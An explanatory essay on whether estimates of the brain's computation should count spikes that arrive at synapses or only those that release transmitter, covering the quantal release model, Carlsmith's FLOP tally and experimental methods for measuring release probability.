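# Counting failed and probabilistic synaptic releases in estimates of brain computation

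## Synapses, vesicles and how brain tallies are made

A synapse is a junction at which one neuron passes a signal to another. A human brain has over a hundred trillion of them, and most people who estimate the brain's computation start with that number. They multiply it by the average rate at which neurons fire, count each resulting event as one or more operations, and compare the total with the operations per second of a digital computer. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for a grant-maker interested in forecasting AI, found this to be the most common approach in the literature.

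At many synapses in the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, most arriving signals release none of the chemical that would carry them to the next cell. The number of arriving signals can therefore be several times the number of releases, and the method for estimating brain computation works equally well with either count.

### One spike, from axon to receiving cell

A neuron signals by firing a spike, a brief swing in the voltage across its membrane that travels down a long fibre called the axon. The axon swells into terminals along its branches, each facing a receiving cell across a gap of roughly 20 nanometres. The terminal contains vesicles, tiny membrane sacs full of a chemical transmitter. A few are docked against the membrane at a patch called the active zone, ready to release their transmitter.

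When the spike reaches the terminal, its voltage opens calcium channels. These channels cluster at the active zone, as *Synaptic Vesicle Recycling at the Developing Presynapse* describes, so calcium briefly reaches a very high concentration in a very small space. *Molecular Physiology of the Neuronal Synapse* reviews how proteins then make the vesicle release its transmitter. Synaptotagmin acts as the calcium sensor. Other proteins, the SNAREs, some on the vesicle and some on the terminal's outer membrane, wind into a tight bundle and pull the two membranes together until they fuse. The vesicle then empties into the gap. Transmitter drifts across and binds to receptors on the receiving cell, many of which are themselves channels. These open, ions flow, and the receiving cell's voltage rises slightly at an excitatory synapse or falls slightly at an inhibitory one. If enough rises overlap to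 push the voltage past a threshold, that cell fires its own spike.

In a failed release, the spike arrives and calcium usually enters, but no vesicle fuses, so nothing crosses the gap and the receiving cell's voltage doesn't change. Such failures are normal because virtually every synapse in the brain is probabilistic, according to Llera Montero, Sacramento and Costa in *Computational roles of plastic probabilistic synapses*.

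A spike may fail to release a vesicle at a site because no vesicle is in position or because the vesicle there does not fuse. Aldahabi, Balint and colleagues (2026), in *Selective, genetically induced increase in synaptic vesicle priming*, therefore write a site's release probability as the probability that it holds a vesicle ready for fusion multiplied by the probability that such a vesicle fuses when a spike arrives.

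In at least one part of the cortex, releases seem to fail mostly because the site has no vesicle ready. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive overfilling of readily releasable pool underlies short-term facilitation*, recorded from neurons in the rat prefrontal cortex and triggered spikes 25 milliseconds apart, using a calcium-binding chemical to slow the refilling of sites. The second response was only 19% as large as the first. The first spike must therefore have used up at least 81% of the ready vesicles, and further tests put the chance that a ready vesicle fuses close to 1. Yet the overall release probability per site was only 0.32. If nearly every ready vesicle fuses, then about seven sites in ten had no ready vesicle when the spike came.

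An experiment by Aldahabi and colleagues in the mouse hippocampus supports the same conclusion. When they altered a protein that readies vesicles for fusion, the release probability per site rose from 0.30 to 0.62, while the number of sites and the response to a single vesicle barely changed. In their model, release probability rises because the sites are better stocked with vesicles, and the chance of fusion stays the same.

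Vesicles also occasionally fuse without a spike. These spontaneous releases are not included in either the count of arriving spikes or the count of arriving spikes that cause a release.

### Contacts, connections and release sites

Neuroscientists use "synapse" to mean more than one thing, and confusing the meanings can make a tally badly wrong. A *contact* is one anatomical synapse, the unit that a microscopist counts. A *connection* is all the contacts that one neuron makes on another. A *release site* is a place within a contact where one vesicle can dock and be released.

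Molnár, Rózsa and colleagues (2016), in *Human pyramidal to interneuron synapses are mediated by multi-vesicular release*, recorded from connected pairs of cells in slices of rat cortex and of human cortex that surgeons had removed to reach deep tumours. In each pair, a pyramidal cell (the main excitatory type) drove a fast-spiking interneuron (an inhibitory type). A connection had about three contacts in both species (3.3 in humans and 2.9 in rats). But the human connections had 20.5 release sites on average and the rat connections 4.7, or 6.2 sites per contact in humans and 1.6 in rats. A single spike can therefore release far more vesicles at a human connection than at a rat one, even though the two have similar numbers of contacts under the microscope.

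Confusing contacts with connections produces an error of similar size. *Estimating the Readily-Releasable Vesicle Pool Size at Synaptic Connections in the Neocortex* (Barros-Zulaica, Rahmon and colleagues, 2019) uses a computer model of a small block of rat cortex. The model has 31,000 neurons, 8 million connections and 37 million contacts, or about 4.6 contacts per connection. Multiplying the firing rate by the number of connections instead of contacts would count just over a fifth of the spike arrivals.

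### The quantal model

The mathematics of transmitter release goes back to experiments on frogs. In *Quantal components of the end-plate potential*, Del Castillo and Katz (1954) weakened a toe muscle's response to its nerve by adjusting the calcium and magnesium in the surrounding bath. The weakened responses varied from one stimulus to the next, but each was a whole-number multiple of a small unit, the same size as the miniature responses that appear when the nerve is inactive. Transmitter thus comes in packets, or quanta, and physiologists now identify a quantum with the contents of one vesicle.

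The model that grew out of this has three parameters. There are *n* release sites; each releases a vesicle with probability *p* when a spike arrives; and each vesicle adds an amount *q*, the quantal size, to the response. In this model *p* is a probability per site. One site on its own contributes *q* with probability *p* and otherwise nothing, so its mean contribution is *pq* and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*)*q*². If the sites act independently and share the same *p* and *q*, the means and variances add up across sites, while the chances of failure multiply:

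mean response = *n* × *p* × *q*

variance = *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × *q*²

chance of complete failure = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

*A Practical Guide to Using CV Analysis* (Brock, Thomazeau and colleagues, 2020) simulates a typical connection between two large pyramidal cells with *n* = 5, *p* = 0.55 and *q* = 0.35 millivolts. The mean response is 0.96 millivolts and the variance is 0.15, so the standard deviation is 0.39 millivolts, or 40% of the mean. All five sites fail together on 1.8% of spikes. The paper then lowers *p* to 0.4 to mimic a lasting weakening of the connection. The mean falls by about a quarter, to 0.70 millivolts, but complete failures become four times as common, at 7.8%. Failure rates and average strength can change by very different amounts, so it is not safe to infer one from the other without knowing *n*.

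The same formula gives a rough check on the recordings of Molnár and colleagues. With 1.5 millimolar calcium in the bath, they estimated *p* per site at 0.17 in the rat. For 4.7 sites, the formula predicts that 42% of spikes should fail across the whole connection (0.83 to the power 4.7), and they observed 39%. In the human tissue, *p* was 0.33, and with 20.5 sites the predicted failure rate is 0.03%, but they measured 2%. The human connections ranged from about 5 sites to 45, and one with 5 sites would fail on 13% of spikes. A few small connections are therefore enough to raise the average failure rate well above the prediction for a connection with the average number of sites.

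Brock and colleagues list the model's assumptions: equal *p* at all sites, equal *q*, at most one vesicle per site per spike, independence between sites, and a fixed number of sites. They find equal *q* the least biologically plausible, since contacts lie at different distances along the receiving cell's branches and their signals shrink as they travel. This does not affect the estimate of failures, because *q* does not appear in the failure formula. However, the formula overstates complete failures when *p* differs between sites. For example, two sites with probabilities 0.1 and 0.7 fail together 27% of the time, whereas two sites at their average of 0.4 fail together 36% of the time. The model still often fits well. In the example recordings that Aldahabi and colleagues show, the number of vesicles released per spike stayed within the binomial prediction's 95% confidence band.

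A fixed *p* is also a simplification, since it describes a synapse that has had time to rest. Gontier and Pfister (2020), in *Identifiability of a Binomial Synapse*, describe a fuller model in which a rapid run of spikes empties release sites faster than they refill, while calcium left over from earlier spikes raises the chance of release at sites that still hold a vesicle. These changes over milliseconds to seconds are called short-term plasticity.

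Researchers have also long disagreed over what *n* counts. On the older view, a contact releases at most one vesicle per spike, so *n* is the number of contacts. *Structural Properties of Synaptic Transmission and Temporal Dynamics* follows that view for pairs of cells in the adult rat, setting *n* to 4 because reconstructions of the cells showed four contacts per connection. Barros-Zulaica and colleagues tried the one-vesicle rule in their model tissue and got responses that varied more from trial to trial than those they had recorded from 33 real pairs. The model matched the recordings better with two to three releasable vesicles per contact. The electron microscope images in *Dynamic nanoscale architecture of synaptic vesicle fusion in mouse hippocampal neurons* directly show more than one vesicle fusing at 9 of the 39 stimulated synapses where fusion was under way.

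If a contact can have several sites, its release probability is higher than that of any one of them. With *m* independent sites, the chance that a spike arrival releases at least one vesicle at the contact is

*p* (contact) = 1 − (1 − *p* per site)ᵐ

For the rat contacts of Molnár and colleagues, with 1.6 sites at 0.17 each, the probability that at least one site releases is 0.26. For the human contacts, with 6.2 sites at 0.33 each, it is 0.92, and the average arrival releases two vesicles. Failures are rare at these human contacts, and a count of vesicles would be higher than a count of arrivals. The data cover one type of connection, in slices, and Molnár and colleagues leave open whether human synapses in general differ from rat synapses in this way. Even so, a tally can be badly wrong if it applies a per-site probability from one paper to whole contacts. From here on, *p* means the probability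 for a contact unless "per site" is stated.

### The standard tally

The usual estimate of the brain's computation is a product of three factors:

operations per second = number of synapses × mean firing rate × operations per event

"Synapses" has to mean contacts, for the reason above. Multiplying the first two factors gives the *arrival count*, the number of times per second that a spike reaches a contact anywhere in the brain. To get the exact count, we would multiply each neuron's firing rate by the number of contacts its axon makes, then add the results. Multiplying the two overall factors gives the same answer only if neurons with many outgoing contacts fire, on average, about as often as neurons with few.

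The third factor is a judgement about how much computation a synapse does when a spike arrives. Carlsmith measures this in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps on a digital computer, such as an addition or a multiplication. His low estimate is one FLOP per arriving spike, on the grounds that the spike raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage by an amount equal to the synapse's strength, and a computer can imitate this with one addition. His high estimate is 100 FLOPs, to allow for the time course of the response and for complications nobody has yet worked out. For the other factors he takes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. Earlier authors mostly used the same method with different inputs, some of them with firing rates of 100 per second, and Carlsmith traces most of the spread in their totals to those inputs.

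Take round figures from within his ranges, 2 × 10¹⁴ contacts and 0.5 spikes per second:

2 × 10¹⁴ contacts × 0.5 spikes per second = 10¹⁴ spike arrivals per second

Now suppose that a quarter of arrivals release anything. The value *p* = 0.25 is only for illustration. It is close to the figure just worked out for rat contacts, but *Loose coupling between Ca2+ channels and release sensors* reports higher medians for connections between pairs of pyramidal cells: 0.50 per site in the prefrontal cortex and 0.66 in the somatosensory cortex. With *p* = 0.25, the *release count* is

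10¹⁴ arrivals per second × 0.25 = 2.5 × 10¹³ releases per second

The other 7.5 × 10¹³ arrivals each second are failures. At one operation per event, the brain performs 100 trillion operations per second if failures are counted, or 25 trillion if only releases are. Better counts of synapses or measurements of firing rates would not change this fourfold difference, because both totals contain those two factors, so their ratio is always 1/*p*.

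Carlsmith's estimate counts one FLOP for each spike that arrives at a synapse, even if the synapse fails to release a vesicle. But he chose one FLOP to represent the change in the receiving cell's voltage, and a failed release doesn't change that voltage. This leaves open whether the brain's operation count should include every arriving spike or only those that trigger a release.

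## Choosing which event to count

When a spike reaches a contact, we could count the arrival, count it only if at least one vesicle fuses, or count every vesicle that fuses. How much the three totals differ depends on the contact. At the rat contacts studied by Molnár and colleagues, most arrivals fail and few release more than one vesicle, so the total depends mainly on whether we count failures. Failures are rare at the human contacts they studied, where the main choice is whether to count a release of several vesicles once or several times.

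The right count depends on the question. If a program simulates the brain by visiting every contact on an axon whenever the neuron fires, its work is proportional to the number of arrivals. The release count is the number of times per second that a signal crosses the gap at a contact. Estimating how much transmitter the brain uses requires the vesicle count, plus the vesicles that fuse spontaneously.

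None of these is exactly the number of times one cell affects another, because a connection usually has several contacts. Suppose it has four, each with *p* = 0.25, and they release independently. A spike then causes one release on average, but all four contacts fail on 32% of spikes (0.75⁴), so only 68% affect the receiving cell. If every connection were like this, the 10¹⁴ arrivals per second in the earlier example would cause 2.5 × 10¹³ releases, but one cell would affect another only 1.7 × 10¹³ times.

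Carlsmith points out in an appendix that an "operation" is any relationship between inputs and outputs that someone chooses to treat as basic, and that the brain contains many of these at different scales. For example, its ion channels open and close far more often than spikes reach synapses. He writes that "you can't just pick a thing to count, and count it", so an estimator has to give a reason for the choice.

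### What Carlsmith counts

Carlsmith counts each "spike through synapse", which he defines as a spike arriving at a synapse, so despite the word "through", his count includes spikes that fail to trigger a release. The number to be added for each spike is the synapse's weight, which he describes as the *expected* size of a spike's effect. On that definition, it makes sense to count an addition even when release fails.

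To see why, take one contact during one short time-step. Let *s* be 1 if a spike arrives and 0 if not. Let *r* be 1 if the contact releases and 0 if it fails. Assume that at most one vesicle fuses, and let *q* be the voltage change it causes. Then

voltage change = *s* × *r* × *q*

A simple simulator replaces *r* with its average, *p*:

voltage change = *s* × (*p* × *q*)

The quantity in brackets is the weight. Replacing a random release with its average effect is called *mean substitution*. If a release adds 0.4 millivolts and *p* is 0.25, the weight is 0.1 millivolts. Over 100 arrivals, the simulator adds 0.1 millivolts 100 times, while the real contact adds 0.4 millivolts about 25 times. Both total about 10 millivolts if we ignore the decay of the voltage between spikes.

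This simulator performs an addition for every arrival, including those that would have released no transmitter in a brain. One FLOP per arrival is therefore a correct count of its work, though it is four times the number of voltage changes in the tissue. Carlsmith doesn't spell this out. Whether mean substitution discards something the brain needs is a separate question.

Carlsmith treats random release as one of several complications that the simple model leaves out, and guesses that capturing it would not take many more FLOPs than a deterministic model. The probability distribution appears to be a simple one (the binomial), and Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised on Carlsmith's report, thought that a computer could sample from an approximation to it with little computation. Carlsmith also has the impression that noise is much easier to add to an information-processing system than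 to limit. He suspects that the brain uses unreliable synapses largely to save resources, since a more reliable synapse needs more release sites. Many neural network models also leave the randomness out.

Christiano's point is the only one of these that directly concerns the number of operations needed, and it depends on the distribution being simple. Erik De Schutter, a neuroscientist whom Carlsmith interviewed, considered that an open question because the brain might manipulate the randomness in computationally complex ways. He agreed that network models almost never include random release. But if he is right that the question is open, this practice is weak evidence, because the models might be missing something. He also said that nobody has proved that random release exists to save energy.

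In discussing random release, Carlsmith considers whether it should raise the budget, but not whether failures should lower it. His high figure of 100 FLOPs per arrival includes a margin for complex manipulations of the randomness, among other things. When he explains how the total might fall below 10¹³ FLOPs per second, he mentions lower firing rates and single operations that cover several spikes, but not failures.

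Given his purpose, I think this is defensible... 

because he is looking for a number of FLOPs per second that would be *enough* to perform the brain's tasks. Counting too many events makes such a claim safer. The same total is too high if a reader takes it as a measure of how often signals cross synapses.

### The same event under other names

Other estimators have used different words but nearly always counted the same event. Carlsmith quotes Ralph Merkle's "synapse operations" (1989), Carver Mead's "complex operations" (1990) and Nick Bostrom's signals "transmitted along these synapses" (1998). Bostrom's wording, read literally, describes releases. But all three multiplied a number of synapses by a rate of incoming spikes, without a release probability, so they counted arrivals. Estimates in which each synapse switches, or performs an analogue multiplication, about once every two seconds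 also count arrivals. Half an event per second is a plausible average firing rate for neurons, and the release rate would be lower. A factor of *p* in the multiplication shows that an estimate counts releases instead.

Some people who make these estimates doubt that a spike's arrival at a synapse should count as even one FLOP. Groups of neighbouring synapses on a dendrite, one of the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs, may combine signals in a way closer to a logical AND or OR than to addition. If so, it matters more whether an estimate counts arrivals or releases. The AND happens in the receiving cell, so its inputs are releases. If two contacts each release independently with probability *p* = 0.25, both inputs are present on only one in sixteen of the occasions when both spikes arrive. A simulator that applied the AND to arrivals would get a positive result every time.

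### The case for counting arrivals

One argument for counting failures is that the neuron sent the spike, the contact responded to it, and the contact is in a different state afterwards.

The sending of the spike is the weakest of these reasons. A neuron fires once, however many contacts its axon has, and Carlsmith counts the decision to fire separately. Carrying the spike to each contact uses energy, but it moves a signal without combining it with anything. Computers also move data, and engineers measure that in bandwidth, not FLOPs.

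The response is a better reason, but its strength depends on why the contact failed. In the prefrontal recordings of Shin and colleagues, most failing sites had no vesicle ready, so the spike could not have caused a release there. A simulator would check whether such a site holds a vesicle and do the arithmetic only if it did. That check is less work than an addition but still some work, so the failure should count as more than zero and less than a full addition.

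The change of state is the strongest reason, and several of the experts Carlsmith interviewed emphasised that a synapse's state changes. The computer scientist Barak Pearlmutter pointed out that the probability of release depends on recent spiking at the synapse (*A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter*, notes published by Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker behind Carlsmith's report). He was unsure how many extra FLOPs this would require, but guessed not many, since a synapse probably stores very little state. A budget of 1 to 100 low-precision FLOPs per arrival sounded about right to him.

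Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, goes further in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Anthony Zador*. He regards it as a historical fluke that the theory of artificial networks has mostly ignored the dependence of synapses on their past activity. Short-term plasticity is his favourite candidate for how the brain keeps information for longer than a single spike or synaptic current lasts. Yet his own rough estimate is a plain arrival count. He multiplies 10¹⁰ neurons in the cortex by 10³ connections each and one spike per second, and gets 10¹³ FLOPs per second. (If "connections" here means partner cells instead of contacts, the number of arrivals is several times higher.)

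Failures affect this changing state differently from releases. In the fuller release model that Gontier and Pfister describe, both leave calcium behind, but only a release uses up a vesicle. A simulator that deleted failures from its records would therefore get the next release probability wrong.

How often this matters depends on spike timing. If spikes reached a contact at random moments, averaging 0.5 per second, only about 5% would come within 100 milliseconds of the one before. The share would be larger for neurons that fire in bursts. At a contact where spikes are far apart, the state has mostly recovered by the next arrival, so the argument from state is weaker there than during a burst.

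Some processes at a synapse may not have to run every time a spike arrives. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone*, Marblestone, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, suggests that a synapse could resemble a machine with dozens of internal states. Its effect might depend on recent spiking, ion concentrations, neuromodulators (chemicals that adjust the behaviour of many neurons), and which receptors and channels are active. His best guess is 10 to 100 FLOPs per arrival. But he adds that slow changes need little computation per millisecond, so calculations that happen on roughly every spike are more likely to raise the estimate.

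Some items on Marblestone's list belong to the sending side and some to the receiving side. Recent spiking affects the terminal whether or not it releases. The receptors for the transmitter have nothing to bind after a failure. A model that reproduces individual releases can therefore charge for the two sides separately:

FLOPs per second = arrivals per second × (*a* + *p* × *b*)

If every arriving spike takes *a* FLOPs and a release takes *b* more, the average is *a* + *pb* FLOPs per arrival, where *p* is the probability of release. Carlsmith cites Rahul Sarpeshkar's estimate of 40 FLOPs for the time course of the response at a synapse, which Sarpeshkar applies to every spike. In a model with random failures, that response occurs only after a release, so *b* is 40. With *p* = 0.25 and, say, *a* = 2, the average is 2 + 0.25 × 40 = 12 FLOPs per arrival, compared with 42 if every arrival needs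 both calculations. A simulator that uses mean substitution doesn't get this reduction, because it calculates a small response to every spike.

### The case for counting releases

A failed release leaves the receiving cell's voltage as it would have been if no spike had arrived. If the operation we care about is one cell's effect on another, a failure is therefore equivalent to no spike at that synapse. Nearly everyone who counts arrivals counts no operation when no spike arrives, so it seems inconsistent to count one for a failure.

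Under what Carlsmith calls the "sparse FLOPs assumption", an estimate includes no FLOPs for the times when a synapse could have received a spike but didn't. He adopts it for simple models in which the synapse's weight stays the same between spikes. Release failures meet a similar condition if *p* is fixed, because a failure then changes nothing on either side of the synapse, but not under short-term plasticity, for the reason just given. The case for counting releases is therefore strongest for the simplest model of a synapse and gets weaker as the model includes more of what happens in the presynaptic terminal.

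The release count also omits the selection of which contacts release transmitter. If a neuron has 1,000 contacts with *p* = 0.25, each spike releases transmitter at about 250 of them, a different set each time, and the effect on the rest of the network depends on which ones they are. In the brain, the separate chemistry of each terminal makes this selection. A computer needs some procedure to make it, and a count of one addition per release does not include that procedure.

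That omission is harmless in a description of the brain. A count of how many times per second transmitter from a spike changes the voltage of a receiving cell doesn't need to include a selection procedure, and it shouldn't include failures. The omission becomes a mistake when someone uses the same number as the amount of computation a simulation needs.

### Multiplying by zero

Artificial neural networks seem to offer a precedent for counting failures. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs a million multiplications and about a million additions, and engineers normally count two million FLOPs even if many of the inputs are zero. Carlsmith cites a white paper from the chip-maker Cerebras that calls multiplying by zero "a waste of silicon, power, and time", and some newer hardware skips it. If three-quarters of the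 inputs are zero, skipping them leaves half a million FLOPs. Counting releases instead of arrivals at *p* = 0.25 gives the same fourfold reduction, so one might argue that failures are like zero inputs and that we should count them as engineers do.

Anyone who counts failures because engineers count zeros should also count the time steps in which no spike arrives, since the product *s* × *r* × *q* is zero in both cases. A simulator that computes this product every millisecond does so 1,000 times per second at each synapse, or 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ times per second across Carlsmith's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. At 0.5 spikes per second, a synapse receives one spike every 2,000 steps. The other 1,999 products are zero because no spike arrives, and failure adds less than one more zero on average. Counting every product would therefore give 2,000 times the number of spike arrivals.

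Carlsmith reports that some experts budget computation by time-step. He thinks the computation that present networks waste on zeros is an engineering challenge, not a fundamental feature of what the brain does. He also cites a large brain simulation by Ananthanarayanan and colleagues (2009) that updated neurons at every time-step but synapses only when an event occurred there. He says the budget could rise by a few orders of magnitude if he is wrong and synapses need computation even between spikes. Whether one counts spike arrivals or releases would then hardly matter.

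An estimate can skip silent steps without having to skip failures, because a machine needs much less computation to detect a silent neuron than a failed release. When a neuron is silent, *s* is zero at all 1,000 of its contacts, so a single check saves 1,000 multiplications. A failure makes *r* zero at one contact on one occasion. The obvious way to find it is to draw a random number for that contact and compare it with *p*, which can take as much computation as the addition it saves, although cleverer algorithms need fewer draws. A closer artificial parallel to failure would be a layer that switches off individual weights at random each time it runs. The machine would have to choose which weights to switch off before it could save multiplications by skipping the zeros.

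The convention also matters when someone compares the brain with a particular computer. If a chip multiplies by zero for silent synapses, those multiplications use up part of its rated speed, so neither an arrival count nor a release count gives the rated speed that a simulation would need. Carlsmith avoids this problem by assuming hardware that performs no FLOPs for silent synapses, so his totals apply directly only to such hardware.

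### Matching the event to the purpose

An estimate should therefore be based on the number of events that trigger the work or effect in question, and on the computation or energy that each of those events requires.

For a simulator that gives each synapse an average weight, the event to count is the arrival of a spike at a synapse. For one that reproduces individual releases, the events are arrivals on the sending side and releases on the receiving side, as in the formula above. For one that updates every synapse at every time-step, the relevant count is the number of time-steps, regardless of neural activity. In a living brain, the number of signals that cross contacts is measured by counting releases, and the amount of transmitter by counting vesicles. How often one cell affects another is measured by counting the spikes that cause at least one release somewhere in the connection.

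An estimate can easily discount failures twice, once in the number of events and again in the value assigned to each. In the earlier example, the weight of 0.1 millivolts already included the 25% chance of release. Cutting 100 arrivals to 25 releases while keeping that weight gives a total of 2.5 millivolts, but the contact delivers 10. A tally that multiplies arrivals by *p* has to give each remaining event the full effect of a release, which here is 0.4 millivolts.

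## Measuring how often a synapse releases

The accuracy of a release count depends on the value used for *p*, which is hard to measure in the cortex. An electrode in a neuron's cell body picks up signals from thousands of contacts. Dürst, Wiegert and colleagues (2022), in *Vesicular release probability sets the strength of individual Schaffer collateral synapses*, point out that the signal from one vesicle shrinks more the further it travels, so single-vesicle responses have no standard size. The four main ways to work around this are to count failures between pairs of cells, analyse how much the responses vary, block receptors as they open, or image the released transmitter under a microscope. The resulting values of *p* are not interchangeable, because some describe a whole connection and others a single release site. Most also come from brain slices in conditions that favour release.

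### Counting failures between pairs of cells

In a paired recording, the experimenter puts electrodes on two connected neurons, makes the first fire, and records the second's voltage. The failure rate is the share of spikes that produce no response. The experimenter sees every spike, so a missing response can't mean that the first neuron stayed silent.

Voinova, Valiullina and colleagues (2016), in *Layer Specific Development of Neocortical Pyramidal to Fast Spiking Cell Synapses*, recorded from pairs of cells in slices of rat cortex, where pyramidal cells excited fast-spiking interneurons. In layer 2/3, near the surface, the median failure rate was 0% in two-week-old rats (69 pairs), 1% at four weeks (71 pairs) and 0% at six weeks (27 pairs). In the deeper layer 5, it was 5% at two weeks and 6% at four. The recording itself raised the release probability in layer 5, where both failure rates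 fell to 2% after 40 minutes as fluid from the electrode mixed with the cell's contents. Voinova and colleagues think that this washed out something that holds down calcium at the release site.

These are failure rates for connections. If a connection has *N* contacts with the same *p*, and they release independently, its failure rate *F* is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so

*p* = 1 − *F*^(1/*N*)

A paired recording gives *F* but not *N*. To get *N*, researchers have to fill both cells with dye and count the places where they touch, or use a typical value from other studies.

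Estimates of *F* can be too high or too low. A response smaller than the background noise looks like a failure, which makes *F* too high. Experimenters usually find connections by averaging the second cell's voltage over many spikes, and a connection that rarely releases may not show up in the average. The pairs they find are then more reliable than the rest, which makes *F* too low.

Some contacts also release transmitter without producing a response. Many excitatory synapses have two kinds of receptor for glutamate, the main excitatory transmitter. AMPA receptors respond at the cell's resting voltage, but magnesium ions block NMDA receptors until the voltage rises. A contact that has only NMDA receptors is therefore silent when the receiving cell is at rest. Yang, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct transmission sites within a synapse for strengthening and homeostasis*, looked for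 silent contacts in slices of mouse visual cortex. They stimulated incoming axons weakly and compared failure rates with the receiving cell held at −60 millivolts, where only AMPA receptors respond, and at +40 millivolts, where both do. About half the contacts were silent in mice 10 to 14 days old, compared with fewer than a fifth at 30 days.

Suppose a connection has four contacts, each with *p* = 0.4, and two are silent, meaning they release transmitter but never cause a voltage change in the receiving cell. All four fail to release on 13% of spikes (0.6⁴), but the receiving cell shows no response on 36% (0.6²). Applying the formula to the 36% with *N* = 4 gives *p* = 0.23, little more than half the true value, so using it would undercount releases. The right average for counting voltage changes in receiving cells would be 0.2, because only half the contacts can cause one.

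### Using the variation between responses

Variance-mean analysis uses the binomial model from the first section. If *M* is the mean response, then *p* is *M*/(*nq*), and putting that into the model's formula for the variance gives

variance = *qM* − *M*²/*n*

The variance is a parabolic function of the mean, *M*. The experimenter changes the calcium in the bath, which changes *p* but should leave *n* and *q* alone, and plots the variance against the mean at each calcium level. The slope near zero gives *q*, the curvature gives *n*, and *p* at any calcium level is then *M*/(*nq*).

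*Optogenetic stimulation reveals distinct modulatory properties of thalamostriatal vs corticostriatal glutamatergic inputs* applies this method to the striatum, a region beneath the cortex, at calcium concentrations of 1, 2 and 4 millimolar. The estimated *p* was 0.51 for axons from the cortex and 0.74 for axons from the thalamus, with nine measurements of each. The response to one vesicle was almost the same size for both, so the difference was in how often the terminals released.

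The method works poorly when *p* is low. The ratio of variance to mean is *q*(1 − *p*), so it falls by only 30% between *p* = 0 and *p* = 0.3, and noise in the recording can hide such a slight bend. Experimenters therefore raise calcium far above its natural level to push *p* past 0.5, where the parabola starts to fall. The method also estimates the probability per release site, not per contact.

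### Blocking receptors as they open

Hessler, Shirke and Malinow (1993) wrote in *The probability of transmitter release at a mammalian central synapse* that nobody had yet measured release probability directly in the central nervous system, and introduced a method that doesn't require counting contacts or sites. It uses MK-801, a drug that enters and blocks NMDA receptor channels only when they are open. Transmitter opens these channels, so each release at a contact disables some of its receptors, while a failure disables none. The response therefore fades faster at contacts that release more often.

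Suppose that each release blocks a fraction *b* of a contact's working channels. On average, one spike then reduces the contact's remaining response by a factor of 1 − *bp*, and the mean response to spike number *k* is proportional to

*p* × (1 − *bp*)^(*k* − 1)

If all contacts had the same *p*, the total response would fall by the same percentage with every spike, but in a mixture it falls quickly at first and then slowly, because the reliable contacts produce a shrinking share of it. With equal numbers of contacts at *p* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.6, and *b* = 0.5, the reliable contacts produce 86% of the first response, 57% of the sixth and 22% of the eleventh. The shape of the decline therefore gives some idea of how much *p* varies, as well as its average.

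This method includes silent contacts, because they have NMDA receptors. Its main weakness is that *b* must come from a separate experiment or a model of the receptor. Any error in *b* causes an error in *p*, because the rate of decline depends only on their product. Contacts that almost never release also contribute so little current that the recording can easily miss them.

### Imaging glutamate at single terminals

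Dürst and colleagues imaged the transmitter as it left the terminal, whereas the other three methods infer *p* from the receiving cell. They added a gene for iGluSnFR to single neurons in cultured slices of rat hippocampus. This protein sits on the cell's surface and glows when it binds glutamate. They then triggered one spike at a time and scanned a terminal every two milliseconds, with the tissue at 33 °C.

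With 1 millimolar calcium in the bath, which Dürst and colleagues describe as close to the level in awake animals, spikes caused a release 26% of the time on average across 27 terminals. At 4 millimolar, the same terminals released 87% of the time. Of these measurements, this is the closest to *p* for a contact. It does not depend on counting contacts, and the temperature was close enough to body heat that cold is unlikely to explain the failures. The spikes also did not seem to be dying out along the axon. If a spike had stopped before reaching two neighbouring terminals, both would have failed together, but when Dürst and colleagues imaged two such terminals on the same axon, their failures did not coincide.

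Fitting the binomial model to the brightness of the flashes gave a median of three releasable vesicles per terminal, each with an 8% chance of release at 1 millimolar calcium. Three such vesicles would give the terminal a *p* of 0.22 (1 − 0.92³), reasonably close to the 0.26 from counting flashes.

Dürst and colleagues identified the stimulated neuron's terminals by their flashes after a spike, so they could easily have overlooked a terminal that hardly ever released. They counted a flash as a release if it exceeded twice the typical size of the background noise. If the noise follows a bell curve, about 2% of failures would also be counted as releases, which matters little at *p* = 0.26 but would turn a true value of 0.05 into 0.07. The sensor detects only glutamate, so the method can't measure release at inhibitory contacts, most of which use a different transmitter. The measurements also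 came from hippocampal synapses in cultured tissue, not from the neocortex, the six-layered sheet that makes up most of the human cortex.

### Why slices can mislead

The average *p* has been measured as high as 0.5 in slices and cultured neurons. In a review, *The low synaptic release probability in vivo*, Borst (2010) argued that it must be much lower in the living brain and listed four possible reasons: living animals are often more mature than the tissue in slices, their neurons fire more, their extracellular calcium is lower, and transmitters lingering around the terminals reduce release.

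Calcium is the easiest of these to check. *Sparse recurrent excitatory connectivity in the microcircuit of the adult mouse*, a survey of connections in mouse and human cortex, explains that a level near 1 millimolar should come closest to conditions in the living brain, but that most earlier studies of this kind used more because larger responses make connections easier to find. The survey itself used 2 millimolar for mouse slices. Voinova and colleagues measured what such a change does to pairs in layer 2/3. Their responses fitted a curve in which the strength of a connection is proportional to

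Ca⁴ / (Ca⁴ + 1.1⁴)

where Ca is the calcium concentration in millimolar. On this curve, the average response at 1 millimolar is 44% of the response at 2. If the number of sites and the effect of a vesicle stay the same, *p* per site falls by the same proportion, so a slice value of 0.5 would become 0.22.

Calcium doesn't explain every difference between laboratories. In the same general type of connection in the rat, Molnár and colleagues found a failure rate of 39% at 1.5 millimolar calcium, while Voinova and colleagues found rates of about 1% in layer 2/3 at 2 millimolar. With the 4.7 sites per connection that Molnár and colleagues estimated, a 1% failure rate implies a release probability (*p*) of 0.62 per site. According to the curve, lowering calcium from 2 to 1.5 millimolar reduces *p* by about 15%, which should raise the failure rate only to about 3%. Something else must account for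 most of the gap, so it would be unwise to take *p* from either paper alone. Possible causes include the age of the animals, the temperature (Voinova and colleagues worked at 20 to 22 °C) and how each group recognised a failure.

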